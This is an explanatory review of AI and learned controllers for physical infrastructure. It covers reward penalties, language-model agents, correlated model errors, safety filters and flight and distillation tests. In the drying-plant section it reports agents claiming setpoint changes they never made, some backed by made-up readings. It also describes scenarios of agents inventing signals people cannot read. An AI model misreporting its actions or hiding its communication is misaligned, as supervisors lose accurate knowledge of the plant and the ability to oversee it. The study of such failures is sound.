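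When engineers write a limit into the reward as a penalty, the best-scoring policy may break the limit if obeying it costs more. Suppose the reward falls by £5 for every hour the tank spends below 1 m, and an hour of pumping costs £12 when electricity is expensive. The policy that scores best leaves the pump off and lets the level drop. A penalty of £1,000 would prevent this, but the policy might then always keep the tank almost full and save hardly any money.

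A hazard that is missing from both the reward and the simulator has no price at all. If the simulator calculates only water levels, slamming a fast valve shut looks harmless. In a real iron pipe, where pressure waves travel at about 1,000 metres per second, suddenly stopping water that flows at 1.5 metres per second raises the pressure by about

1,000 kg/m³ × 1,000 m/s × 1.5 m/s = 1.5 million pascals

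That is about 15 times atmospheric pressure, and it could burst the pipe.

Conditions can also differ from those in training. A policy trained on readings one minute old might learn to correct 70% of the error each minute, which is safely below the stability limit of 100%. If congestion makes the readings two minutes old, the limit falls to 62%, and the same policy makes the water level oscillate. A conventional controller that corrected 70% would cause the same oscillation, but an engineer could calculate its limit from a few constants. A neural network may respond differently at every water level, so testing has to cover many more cases.

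Even a well-trained policy can misjudge the state of the plant if it receives too few measurements. Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a policy from KTH, a university in Stockholm, that defends an industrial network by resetting machines, including the processes that run two water tanks. Every 30 seconds it receives six counts of network traffic and has to infer from them how far an intruder has got, and a wrong inference could interrupt a healthy tank.

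The best version maintained 500 estimates of the network's state and did almost as well as a policy with full information. But it calculated those estimates with a model of the attacker's behavior, which a real defender might not have. The researchers used an emulated network, did not test other layouts or types of attack, and left operational safety for later work.

### How a language-model agent chooses a command

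*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a language-model agent as a three-step loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts through the available tools and observes the outcome, then starts again. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns its text into actions and the results back into text.

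At the tank, the harness might write "depth 2.5, price high, demand rising" and list the permitted commands. The model generates its reply a few letters at a time, picking each fragment using probabilities calculated from all the text so far, so the same reading can produce different commands. No reward guides the choice at this stage, but the instructions can leave out a hazard just as a reward can, for example by asking for low costs without mentioning burst pipes.

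The text can also misrepresent the plant. If the model takes "2.5" to mean metres when the sensor reports feet, the tank holds less than a third of the water it appears to. A PID controller configured with the wrong units would make the same mistake every time, so an engineer would probably notice when first switching it on. An agent, however, may interpret the number correctly in ten tests and wrongly in the eleventh.

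Slow replies are another weakness. An agent that calls the model five times, at four seconds each, needs 20 seconds to produce a command, which would have taken nearly all the time available in Spain. Some calls can also take much longer than average. If the agent runs every five minutes and one call in 100 takes a minute, it will have about 14 slow calls a day, and something else has to control the plant during each one.

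Some designers add a step to catch bad commands. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes a correction for a fault and another tests it in a simulation of the faulty plant. If the simulated plant breaks a limit or enters an unsafe mode, the agents receive a report of what went wrong and try again. This check adds time to an already slow process, and if the fault was misdiagnosed, a harmful command may pass the simulation.

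### Cooling systems and a distillation column

Google's data centres are the best-known example of learned control. In 2016 its subsidiary DeepMind announced that neural networks trained on past sensor data had cut the energy used for cooling at a data centre by up to 40%. People then carried out the software's recommendations, but in 2018 Google announced that the software was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

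Every five minutes, the 2018 system takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the best one that meets the safety constraints. It discards actions whose effects it cannot predict confidently. It is therefore closer to an optimiser with a learned model of the plant than to a policy that maps readings straight to commands. The data centre's own control system then checks each command against limits set by the operators, who can return to conventional rules at any time.

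Google said the energy savings grew from about 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months. These are company figures, and they don't measure safety. The announcement omits how often the local system rejected a command. That rate would be a better guide to how the software would behave without the local system.

Two later trials are better documented. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments that DeepMind and Google ran with the building-equipment company Trane at two commercial sites, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. The team was also assessing its own product, and it names evaluation as one of the main difficulties. No two days have the same weather and occupancy, so it is hard to tell how much energy the old controller would have used.

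An algorithm from the automation company Yokogawa ran a distillation process at a JSR chemical plant in Japan for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The algorithm ran only this part of the plant, although the companies' announcement called it autonomous control of a chemical plant. It had to keep the product pure and the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. According to the companies, conventional automation could not do this, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand.

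Yokogawa trained the controller in a simulator and checked it against past operating data before connecting it to the plant. The companies say the product met its specification throughout and the controller handled changes in the weather. In March 2023 Yokogawa announced that ENEOS Materials, which by then owned the plant, had adopted the controller permanently after about a year of use. Yokogawa claimed steam consumption was about 40% lower than under manual control. Manual control may be a weak baseline, because people cannot adjust valves every few seconds all day.

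Thirty-five days is also too short to reveal rare failures. A controller that caused a serious upset once every 12 days on average would still have about a 5% chance of running for 35 days without one. By the same reasoning, a full year without an upset would only rule out rates higher than about one every four months.

In the newest large example, announced in late 2025, Yokogawa and the Saudi oil producer Aramco said that several of these controllers were running the part of the Fadhili gas plant where a liquid called amine removes acidic gases. The companies claimed savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and about 5% in electricity. This goes further than the Japanese plant because several learned controllers act on one process. The savings don't show how well the controllers work when one of them fails.

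### Faster machines and newer agents

Learned policies can also act faster than any person could. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) used one to shape the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor in Lausanne. The policy commanded 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller started each experiment before the policy took over, and the experiments lasted seconds, so they demonstrate speed and precision but not endurance.

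*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) reports a longer test of a learned policy, lasting 39 days over the Pacific. The balloons steer by rising or sinking into winds that blow in different directions. The policy kept them near their target better than the operator's previous algorithm, which is a stronger baseline than manual control. The learned controllers in the motorway trial near Nashville also worked outside the laboratory.

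Language-model agents are only beginning to be used on real equipment. In April, the manufacturing software company Sight Machine (2026) announced groups of agents that first recommend settings to factory staff. Customers can later let the agents control specific settings directly. The product was still in preview, so the announcement is better evidence of what the company intends to sell than of what factories do. Two research projects put fixed checks between a language model and the equipment. *OperAItor* (2026) used a simulated distillation plant, and *Narrow and Deep* (2026) used a real air-drying plant.

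All these examples probably give too favourable a picture, because companies have little reason to announce a trial that went badly.

### The sensor that drifted

The Swedish research institute RISE asked AI agents to monitor a timber dryer in a simulated sawmill, diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. A humidity sensor gradually became inaccurate. According to the electronics magazine etn.se, none of the models identified the fault. The simulated timber was damaged, and no alarm went off.

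Sensor drift is hard to detect in a feedback loop because the controller keeps the reading on target. Suppose the error in the water tank's sensor grows each day, so that it reads a further 1 cm too low. The controller holds the reading at 3 m, so the display looks normal while the real level rises by 1 cm a day and reaches the rim after 100 days. The extra water is only 100 litres a day, too little to notice in the supply of several streets. Someone would need a second sensor, or a visit to the tank, to find the fault in time.

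Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, says that an agent can perform only as well as the information from its tools allows. The meaning of a reading also depends on the machine, since 50 degrees may be normal in a timber dryer but a sign of a serious fault in a cooling system. RISE is working on ways to label data with the sensor's location, its units and the range of plausible values.

The magazine does not name the models or say how many times RISE ran the test. It also gives no baseline, so an experienced operator or a simple statistical check might have caught what the agents missed, or nobody could have seen it in the data. The result is a good reason not to rely on such agents to find faulty sensors, but it doesn't show whether they are better or worse than the alternatives.

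### Writing the program instead of running the plant

A language model can also write the control program in advance, leaving a conventional PLC to run it. The finished program is ordinary code, so it avoids the model's slow and variable replies, and engineers can read and test it. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how well such programs work by connecting each one to a simulated plant in which grippers, lifts and conveyors take time to respond.

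The benchmark has 100 tasks. Easy tasks involve one function, medium tasks involve several functions of one job, and hard tasks involve separate jobs that share equipment. Starting positions and response times vary, which gives 473 cases. Each of six models wrote three programs per task, without tools, feedback or a chance to revise, which gives 1,419 trials per model. The table combines the success rates for the two types of task, moving machinery and handling materials. The violation rates cover only programs that ran.

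| Model | Success, easy | Success, medium | Success, hard | Safety violations on hard tasks (motion / handling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 84% | 25% | 65% / 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 69% | 19% | 63% / 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 83% | 14% | 75% / 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | 72% | 3% | 73% / 53% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75% | 51% | 1% | 50% / 62% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 1% | 0% | 38% / 57% |

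Reference programs completed all 473 cases without a violation, so all the tasks were possible. Their results do not measure human skill, because nobody asked engineers to write the programs in one attempt under the same conditions.

One typical mistake was to wait for a fixed time instead of checking that the previous action had finished. A program commands a gripper to close, waits, and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow but still within specification, the lift rises without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, so someone who reads the code without thinking about the gripper may find nothing wrong.

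When GPT-5.5's programs passed a simple check of their format and connections, 37% of cases still ended in failure or a safety violation. Four more elaborate methods, in which the model generated a program and then verified it, did not consistently improve the results. In one case, the program waited forever for a receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece, because the receiver could confirm this only after the program released it. The program had passed its checks because they were based on the same misunderstanding.

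The steep fall in performance between medium and hard tasks fits the other evidence on automation, because separate jobs can interfere with each other in the hard tasks. But Kim and colleagues did not compare their simulated plant with measurements from real equipment, and a model that could run its program and try again after a failure might do much better.

### Do copies of one model fail together?

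In farming, a monoculture is a single crop variety planted everywhere, so one disease can destroy the whole harvest. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan applied the idea to software in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021). They showed mathematically that when several employers switch to the same algorithm for ranking applicants, they can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own earlier judgement.

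The worry with physical equipment is that many controllers will give the same bad command at once. Suppose ten companies each run 5,000 of a region's 50,000 home batteries, and each fleet can draw 25 MW. The regional line has 120 MW of spare capacity, so it overloads if five fleets charge at full power together. Each company's controller wrongly orders full charging on 2% of busy evenings.

| How the ten controllers' mistakes are related | How often the line overloads |
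|---|---|
| Independent | About one busy evening in 1.4 million |
| One mistake in ten affects all the controllers | About one in 500 |
| Identical models with identical readings | One in 50 |

Each controller is equally accurate in every row, so a company that tests only its own controller would see 2% each time and could not tell which row it was in.

The best measurements of shared errors come from text models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a job application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

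Errors were more correlated between models from the same company or with the same architecture. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both the company and the architecture differed. Buying a second model from a competitor may therefore add less diversity than it seems to, and this problem may grow as models improve.

The 60% figure applies only to questions that both models get wrong. It doesn't measure how often that happens. If each model is wrong on 10% of questions, both could be wrong on anything from none to 10% of them. The figure matters most in a system that takes a majority vote, where two identical wrong answers can outvote a correct one.

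It is uncertain how far these results apply to valves and batteries. Controllers at different sites receive different readings, which should make their mistakes less alike. Feedback may also correct a bad command at the next step, which doesn't happen with a wrong answer on a test. But a shared price or weather forecast gives many controllers the same input at once. Copies of a language model might also act on the same misunderstanding even when their exact wording differs. In PLCWorld, the program and its checks shared a misunderstanding in this way.

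No comparable measurement on physical plants seems to exist. Most of the field trials tested one system at one site and measured energy or product quality. The motorway trial put learned controllers in 100 cars at once, but its purpose was to smooth traffic. The claim that copies of a model will fail together on real equipment is therefore an inference from text tasks, the mathematics and conventional devices with identical settings. The conventional devices are the strongest evidence, because solar inverters and data centres with identical thresholds have already reacted together.

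### When sharing a controller helps

Putting devices under one controller can also prevent them from moving together. A single service that commands all 50,000 batteries can divide the line's capacity among them, but ten separate services that all receive a low price cannot do this unless they exchange information. Similarly, one controller for all four of the tank's inlet valves could keep their total correction below the stability limit however many were working.

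Batteries run by separate copies of the same model will all charge at once if they act on the same price, while a coordinated system takes the other batteries into account. Separate copies can still take turns if each one receives a different number and a rule for when to start.

Some evidence suggests that learning helps with coordination. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) cites a study of a smart grid, an electricity network with extensive communication and automation, in which controllers learned when it was worth exchanging messages. They sent up to 30–40% fewer messages, and the voltage was at least as stable as before. Fewer messages would reduce the risk of a signalling storm. The paper doesn't describe any test on a physical grid, and the nearest evidence from real equipment is again the motorway trial.

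Coordination reduces accidental conflicts between devices, but a wrong command from a single coordinator reaches all of them. Whether coordination is safer on balance depends largely on how the batteries respond when the coordinator sends a wrong command or none at all. A limit that each battery enforces for itself would help in both cases.

### Scenarios of interacting agents

Darius and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS explore how AI agents could destabilise a power grid. They assume that agents will work at every level, from washing machines and home batteries to national control rooms and international electricity trading. They present this as plausible in the near future, not as a description of today's grid.

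In one scenario, an optimistic forecast of renewable power leads several trading agents to buy electricity. The price rises slightly, and other agents that follow price trends buy too. News services report the increase, which attracts more buyers. Eventually prices no longer reflect supply and demand, and then they crash. The feedback loop is like those in conventional systems, but it involves news and prices instead of voltage.

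A price crash can trip a power line only if equipment responds to the price, as the 50,000 batteries do, and limits on the equipment or the grid fail to contain that response. To show that such a cascade is likely, and not just possible, an analysis must include how many megawatts move, how quickly, and how much reserve is available to offset them.

In another scenario, agents that train together develop their own signals. These can be very efficient, but people may be unable to interpret them. If the signals keep changing, security software can't easily tell normal traffic from an attack. Darius and colleagues also warn that the agents' coordination may break down when conditions change or a new agent joins. These are reasonable concerns for designers. A grid operator could avoid much of the problem by requiring agents to use fixed, readable messages, though this would make communication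 somewhat less efficient.

The evidence behind the different parts of such scenarios varies a great deal:

| Step in the scenario | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Many devices respond to one price | Simulations of households with conventional software |
| Pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without an agreement | A simulation of vehicle-charging companies, which found a moderate effect |
| Agents invent signals that people can't read | Research experiments |
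| One automatic disconnection causes another | Real events in Spain and Virginia, with conventional equipment |
| Interacting AI agents cause a blackout | None |

Darius and colleagues cite real blackouts, including one in Italy in 2003 and one in Ukraine in 2015, when a cyberattack cut power to about 225,000 households, but interacting AI agents caused neither of these two.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 226 sources on the security of critical infrastructure that uses the most capable AI models. They argue that operators who share a model also share its weaknesses, so a single compromised update could affect many of them at once. They add that automatic protection systems could amplify a disturbance by reacting to each other. Only 23 of their sources concern the spread of failures between systems, and they call this evidence sparse. The size of the risk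 is therefore uncertain, and the small number of sources doesn't show that it is low, since such failures would be hard to observe.

In Spain and Virginia, conventional automation had already left operators almost no time to react. This seems to weaken one argument by Thapa and colleagues, who contrast physical failures, which they say spread over hours and leave operators time to respond, with failures that AI could spread at the speed of automation. AI might still make matters worse by connecting systems that used to be separate, or by making the cause harder to find afterwards.

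In their Australian report, Reid and colleagues examine who could prevent failures between agents rather than predicting a particular disaster. They distinguish three situations. If one battery company runs all the agents, it can change any of them. If several companies share a line under the grid operator's rules, each controls only its own agents and depends on those rules. If households buy agents from anyone and connect them to public price data, nobody may be in charge of the whole system. A well-understood danger can therefore persist because no one has the authority to fix it.

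The report covers language-model agents in organisations generally, with examples such as claims processing and customer service. It describes reinforcement learning only as a possible application of its framework. It is more useful for assigning responsibility than for estimating how likely a blackout is.

Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional disaster in July 2028 that begins with a software bug at a large internet company. Agents at other firms rush to rent replacement servers, and cloud companies' agents mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out. Firms switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power companies impose rolling blackouts. Fiction like this can suggest questions for engineers to investigate, such as how much electricity demand a region's private servers could add and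 how quickly.

### Gartner's forecast for 2028

The consultancy Gartner predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. According to the Finnish electronics magazine etn.fi, the forecast concerns operator error, not a cyberattack. A faulty update script, a wrong model parameter or a simple change of settings could cause the shutdown. In Gartner's example, a grid's AI mistakes a peak in demand for instability and disconnects customers unnecessarily.

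The magazine's account of Gartner's forecast includes no probability or method. Gartner may have a method that the account leaves out, but as reported, the forecast is an expert opinion with a date. It isn't a record of such an event and shouldn't count as evidence that one is likely.

Gartner recommends testing updates on a full simulation of the plant before installing them, which would catch some of these mistakes. It also recommends a mandatory override so people can take control of any AI that supports critical infrastructure. But people can't take over in time when a grid is seconds from collapse, so the fallback there would have to be automatic.

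Gartner's forecast is also vague about what counts as a shutdown. If a learned controller disrupted a G20 country's phone calls as badly as KDDI's conventional router did in Japan, but didn't stop them completely, people could reasonably disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

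## Can a safety filter make a learned controller safe?

A safety filter is an automatic fallback that checks every command a controller proposes and changes or blocks any that could lead to an unsafe state. The argument for safety depends on the filter and the plant, so the controller can be a neural network or a language model whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. For some filters, that argument is a mathematical proof. But the proof covers only the limits engineers have written down, and it applies to a model of the plant, which the real plant may not match.

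### Switching to a simpler controller

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the simplex architecture in the 1990s. A complex, untrusted controller normally runs the plant, with a simple, thoroughly checked controller as a backup. A monitor switches to the backup before recovery becomes impossible. The backup can be slow or wasteful because it only has to keep the plant safe.

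The hard part is deciding when to switch. Suppose the water company has a larger tank whose level must stay below 10 m. (All flows here are in metres of water level per minute.) A learned controller sets the inflow, up to a maximum of 2, and customers draw 0.5. The trusted controller simply shuts the inlet valve, which takes one minute to close from fully open, so the inflow falls by 2 each minute. The level keeps rising until the inflow has dropped to 0.5:

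further rise = (2 − 0.5)² ÷ (2 × 2) ≈ 0.56 m

If the monitor checks the tank every six seconds, the level can rise another 0.15 m between checks. The monitor therefore has to switch at about 9.28 m, even though the tank still looks safe. If customers might stop drawing water, it has to switch at 8.8 m.

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that switching in principle restricts the untrusted controller least, but can make a machine jerk back and forth. At the tank, the trusted controller would lower the level slightly and hand back control, and the learned controller would immediately raise it again. One remedy is to hand back control only once the level has fallen to, say, 8 m.

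### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows a filter to adjust commands gradually instead of switching. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) of the plant's state *x* that is zero or positive when the plant is safe. For the tank, *h* is the remaining margin, 10 m minus the level. They also need a model of how the state changes:

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)·*u*

Here *u* is the command, *f* is what the plant does without it, and *g* is the command's effect. The filter then picks the command closest to the controller's proposal for which

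∇*h*·(*f* + *g·u*) ≥ −α*h*

The gradient ∇*h* measures how *h* changes with each part of the state, so the left side is the margin's rate of change. The constant α limits how fast the margin may shrink.

At the tank, *f* is −0.5 because customers draw water, *g* is 1, and ∇*h* is −1 because a higher level means a smaller margin. If the level is 9 m and α is 0.1 per minute, the condition becomes

−(−0.5 + *u*) ≥ −0.1 × 1, so *u* ≤ 0.6

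The filter cuts a proposed inflow of 2 to 0.6. It would leave a proposal of 0.4 alone.

With this α, the margin can shrink by no more than about 10% a minute. A 1 m margin is still at least 37 cm after ten minutes and 5 cm after thirty, and it never reaches zero. If the level started at exactly 10 m, the filter would allow an inflow of at most 0.5, which equals the outflow.

The choice of α is a compromise. At 0.1 per minute, the filter would limit the inflow to 1.5 even in an empty tank. At 1 per minute, it would allow the full inflow of 2 up to a level of 8.5 m, but the valve would have to react faster near the top.

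When there are several commands, "closest" usually means the smallest sum of squared changes. If the tank had two inlets with proposed inflows of 1.2 and 0.8, the filter would take 0.7 from each, leaving 0.5 and 0.1. The smaller inlet would lose almost all its flow, so engineers may want to give its changes more weight. A computer can usually solve this kind of problem quickly enough to run the filter at every step. According to Wang and colleagues, finding a valid *h* is much harder, because no general formula exists.

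### How a slow valve breaks the guarantee

The calculation above assumes that the inflow obeys the filter at once. Suppose instead that the valve takes three minutes to close. Fire crews are drawing water, so the outflow is 2, the valve is fully open, and the level is steady at 9 m. The filter allows this because the permitted inflow is 2.1. Then the crews stop, the outflow falls to 0.5, and the filter immediately orders an inflow of 0.6. But the valve can reduce the inflow by only about 0.67 each minute:

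further rise = (2 − 0.5)² ÷ (2 × 0.67) ≈ 1.69 m

The level passes 10 m after about 49 seconds and peaks near 10.7 m. The filter calculated every command correctly, but its model left out the valve.

Engineers can repair this by including the valve's position in the state and subtracting the water that will still enter while the valve closes. If *v* is the current inflow and is above 0.5, the new margin is

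*h* = 10 − level − (*v* − 0.5)² ÷ (2 × 0.67)

At 9 m, this limits the inflow to about 1.65, provided customers always draw at least 0.5. The tank would run a little lower during a fire, but it wouldn't overflow when the crews stopped.

For more complicated machines, a standard method extends barrier functions to commands that take effect indirectly. Wang and colleagues tried it on a simulated racetrack car, whose commands change its speed and turning rate, which then change its position. Because the method ignores limits on acceleration and steering, it classified many states as safe even though the car could not stay on the track from them.

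### Reachability and prediction

Reachability analysis accounts for such limits from the start. For each state, it calculates the smallest margin that would occur if the controller gave the best possible commands from then on. If that value is negative, no commands can keep the plant safe. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set, so a filter based on it can avoid unnecessary caution.

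The disadvantage is the amount of calculation. The car's state has five variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and turning rate), and Wang and colleagues used a grid of about 159 million points. A sixth variable with 50 values would raise that to about 8 billion. They put the practical limit at about six variables on standard hardware, unless the problem has a structure that simplifies it. Neural networks can approximate the answer for larger systems, but engineers then have to check the approximation.

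A predictive filter instead does its calculations while the plant runs. In each cycle, it simulates the proposed command followed by a plan that ends in a known safe state. Suppose the tank with the three-minute valve is at 8 m with the valve fully open, and the controller proposes to leave it open for another 12 seconds. This would add 0.3 m, and closing the valve afterwards would add 1.69 m. The level would peak at 9.99 m, so the filter allows the proposal. Twelve seconds later, the same proposal fails, and the filter starts closing the valve according to the plan it has already checked.

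| Method | What it guarantees | What model it needs | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | The plant stays in a chosen safe set, which may be smaller than necessary | Equations for the plant and a valid *h* | Usually low while running, but *h* can be hard to find |
| Reachability analysis | It finds the largest safe set, as accurately as the grid allows | Full equations, with limits on the commands | Very high, but mostly before the plant runs |
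| Predictive filter | A checked plan to reach a safe state is always available | A simulator and a known safe state | Repeated in every cycle, within a deadline |

All three guarantees apply to the model. If the tank's outflow can fall below the value in the model, even the largest safe set may contain levels that are too high.

### Proofs about the network itself

Engineers can also try to prove that a neural network is safe without a filter. Verification software works with ranges instead of single readings. For example, it might take every level between 9.0 and 9.1 m, calculate the range of commands the network could give, and use a model of the tank to find the range of levels that could follow. It then repeats the calculation from the new range, one time step after another. If every range stays below 10 m, the controller is safe for the period covered from any starting level between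 9.0 and 9.1 m.

The ranges tend to widen during the calculation. Suppose two neurons always output the same number, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but simple range arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. A proof may therefore fail because the calculation was too rough, even if the controller is safe.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a more exact method to prove some properties of 300-neuron networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Newer tools can handle larger networks, but a language model with billions of internal values is far too large for them. Like a test, a proof covers only one version of a network.

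### Fourteen tests on a fighter jet

In September 2024, a filter based on barrier functions flew on the VISTA, a modified F-16 used to test new control software. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe 14 tests during five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. They believe these were the first flights of such a filter on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

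In these tests the filter supervised a human pilot, but the VISTA can also fly under AI control. The team told the pilot to try to break the limits on altitude, g-force and position. A pilot who gives bad commands on purpose is a reasonable stand-in for a faulty AI, although an AI might produce combinations of commands that a pilot would never try.

The filter didn't search for the closest safe command. It simulated a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculated the smallest safety margin *h* along the way. It then blended the two sets of commands:

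command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β*h*)

The constant β sets how early the filter intervenes. The backup command makes up 5% of the blended command when β*h* is 3, half when β*h* is 0.7, and all of it when the margin *h* reaches zero. Blending requires less calculation than a search, which is useful for an aircraft model with eight variables.

Singletary and colleagues report that the filter succeeded in all 14 tests. In one, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. In others, the filter turned the aircraft away from a forbidden area while the pilot steered towards it.

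The filter kept its own commands within the g-force limits, but the measured g-force exceeded them by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The aircraft also bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, as control alternated between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. The team could have reduced the bouncing by giving the pilot less authority, but chose not to.

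The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. The filter did not limit the aircraft's pitch or angle of attack, and the team suggests that adding such limits might help.

Fourteen is also a small number of tests. A filter that failed one test in six would still have about an 8% chance of passing them all. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety technology, so independent tests would be useful.

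### A language model in charge of a distillation column

Language-model agents usually choose setpoints, so a filter has more time to check each choice in detail. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested this on a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Every five minutes, a language model proposed purity targets for the products at the top and bottom of the column. Conventional controllers then adjusted the flows.

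Before each change, a rule-based gate copied the state of the simulated column and ran the copy forward for 30 minutes with the proposed targets. If the copy broke any of nine limits, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last targets it had accepted.

In 200 runs, the gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590, 534 of them for the same reason. The top product's specified purity of 99% was also the upper safety limit. The conventional controllers settled up to 0.06 percentage points above their target, so the copy broke the limit even when the language model had proposed exactly the right purity.

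Rosenthal also sorted the same 590 blocks by their effect:

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Corrected a proposal that departed from the specification | 318 |
| Replaced the specification with itself, so nothing changed | 221 |
| Ended the run, because the gate had no earlier accepted target | 51 |

The 534 and the 318 add up to 262 more than 590, so at least 262 blocks belong to both groups. In those cases, a badly placed limit triggered the gate, but the block also removed a bad proposal. Rosenthal calls the 318 proposals harmful. The evidence is mainly that the product stayed closer to its specification when the gate intervened, which does not show that the gate prevented 318 accidents.

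At one operating point, the column could not run at all because the conventional controllers overshot the limit within six simulated seconds, so the gate rejected the first command in all 50 runs. Rosenthal suggests setting the target slightly inside the limit, which would prevent most of the blocks, but has not tested this. A target of 98.9% would leave a margin bigger than the largest overshoot.

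The gate was also slow to catch gradual mistakes. In some runs, the language model used the column's drifting purity as its new target and followed it away from the specification. Each small step passed the 30-minute check. By the time the gate intervened, the last accepted target had drifted too, so the gate stopped the column from getting much worse but didn't bring it back. At the worst-affected operating point, the gate still reduced the typical accumulated error from 6.4 to 0.49.

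Giving the language model one extra instruction worked better. In a separate test without the gate, the instruction reduced runs with this mistake from six in ten to none. A filter can limit the damage from a misunderstanding, but if engineers can find the misunderstanding, correcting it is better.

The gate's model was an exact copy of the column it protected, which would be impossible in a real plant. The study therefore doesn't show how well the gate would work with an imperfect model.

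### Simple limits on a real drying plant

The air-drying plant in *Narrow and Deep* used simpler checks on real equipment. Every command from a language-model agent had to pass through one program, which checked whether the agent could change that setpoint, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed anything. The program then checked the size of the step, the total change in the past hour and over the whole run, and the time since the last change.

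The agents brought the air to the target humidity or temperature in 12 of 14 runs. They sent 61 commands to the program, which rejected 25. Of the rejected commands, 15 were for a setpoint that was off limits, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one exceeded the limit on step size. The researchers had not told the agents which setpoint they could change or what the limits were, so the rejection rate partly reflects the design of the test.

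Fixed limits suit this plant partly because the chamber's temperature takes hours to respond, so a bad setpoint does little harm at first. They also need no model of the plant while it runs. But engineers still have to know which ranges are safe, and a combination of changes can be dangerous even if each change is within its own safe range.

In at least four runs, agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent gave no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes, some with made-up readings to confirm them. The program's log recorded every command correctly, but a supervisor who relied on the agent's reports would have misunderstood the state of the plant.

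If an agent's proposals keep failing the checks, something else has to take over. *From Detection to Action* proposes a time limit, after which a separate safety system runs a fixed strategy. This design resembles the simplex architecture. The paper tests its framework only in simulation.

### How filters fail

Even a small error in the model can defeat a barrier function. Suppose the tank's valve responds instantly but delivers 20% more water than the filter assumes. With α at 0.1 per minute, the level no longer stops below 10 m:

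1.2 × (0.5 + 0.1*h*) = 0.5, so *h* ≈ −0.83 m

The water level settles at about 10.83 m. With α at 1 per minute, it would settle at about 10.08 m, because the filter reacts more strongly once the level passes the limit. A sensor that reads 30 cm too low would raise either level by 30 cm.

Engineers can design for the worst error they expect. If the valve might deliver 20% too much, the filter should allow a command of at most 0.5 at 9 m, instead of 0.6. This makes the plant less productive when the valve is accurate, and it doesn't protect against a larger error.

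A filter can also get a machine stuck. For example, a delivery robot's controller might steer straight towards a destination behind a wide pillar. The filter slows the robot as it approaches and stops it in front of the pillar. The robot avoids a collision but stays there, because the controller keeps commanding it forward, the filter keeps blocking the command, and neither steers it around the pillar.

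A filter can also keep its chosen limit while other variables grow without bound, as Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) show in *When are safety filters safe?* For example, a filter might keep one tank below 10 m by sending the surplus to a second tank until that one overflows. Choi and colleagues derive mathematical conditions under which the whole system stays within bounds, and recommend checking them before using a filter. They tested these conditions on numerical examples, not on real equipment.

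Sometimes no command satisfies every safety limit. Suppose the tank's pump overheats if the inflow is below 0.7. At 9 m, the filter requires an inflow of at most 0.6, so no inflow meets both limits. The filter should have kept the level from passing 8 m, where the maximum permitted inflow is 0.7. Engineers could also give one limit priority, for example by letting the filter stop the pump, but they have to choose in advance.

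### A thousand heaters on one cable

The aircraft, the distillation column and the drying plant each had one filter for one machine. A fleet also has a shared limit that no single machine can check. Suppose 1,000 homes share a cable that can carry 2 MW, and each has a 3 kW heater with a learned controller. Each heater's filter keeps the room below 24 °C and the power at or below 3 kW. On a cold evening, every heater runs at full power and stays within its own filter's limits, but together they draw 3 MW, which is more than the cable can carry.

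One solution is a central filter that limits total power, as for the 50,000 home batteries. It can reduce each heater to 2 kW or, if the heaters only switch on and off, let up to 666 run at once. Reachability analysis would be infeasible with 1,000 room temperatures, but the central filter has to track only the total power to protect the cable. However, it depends on reliable communication with the heaters.

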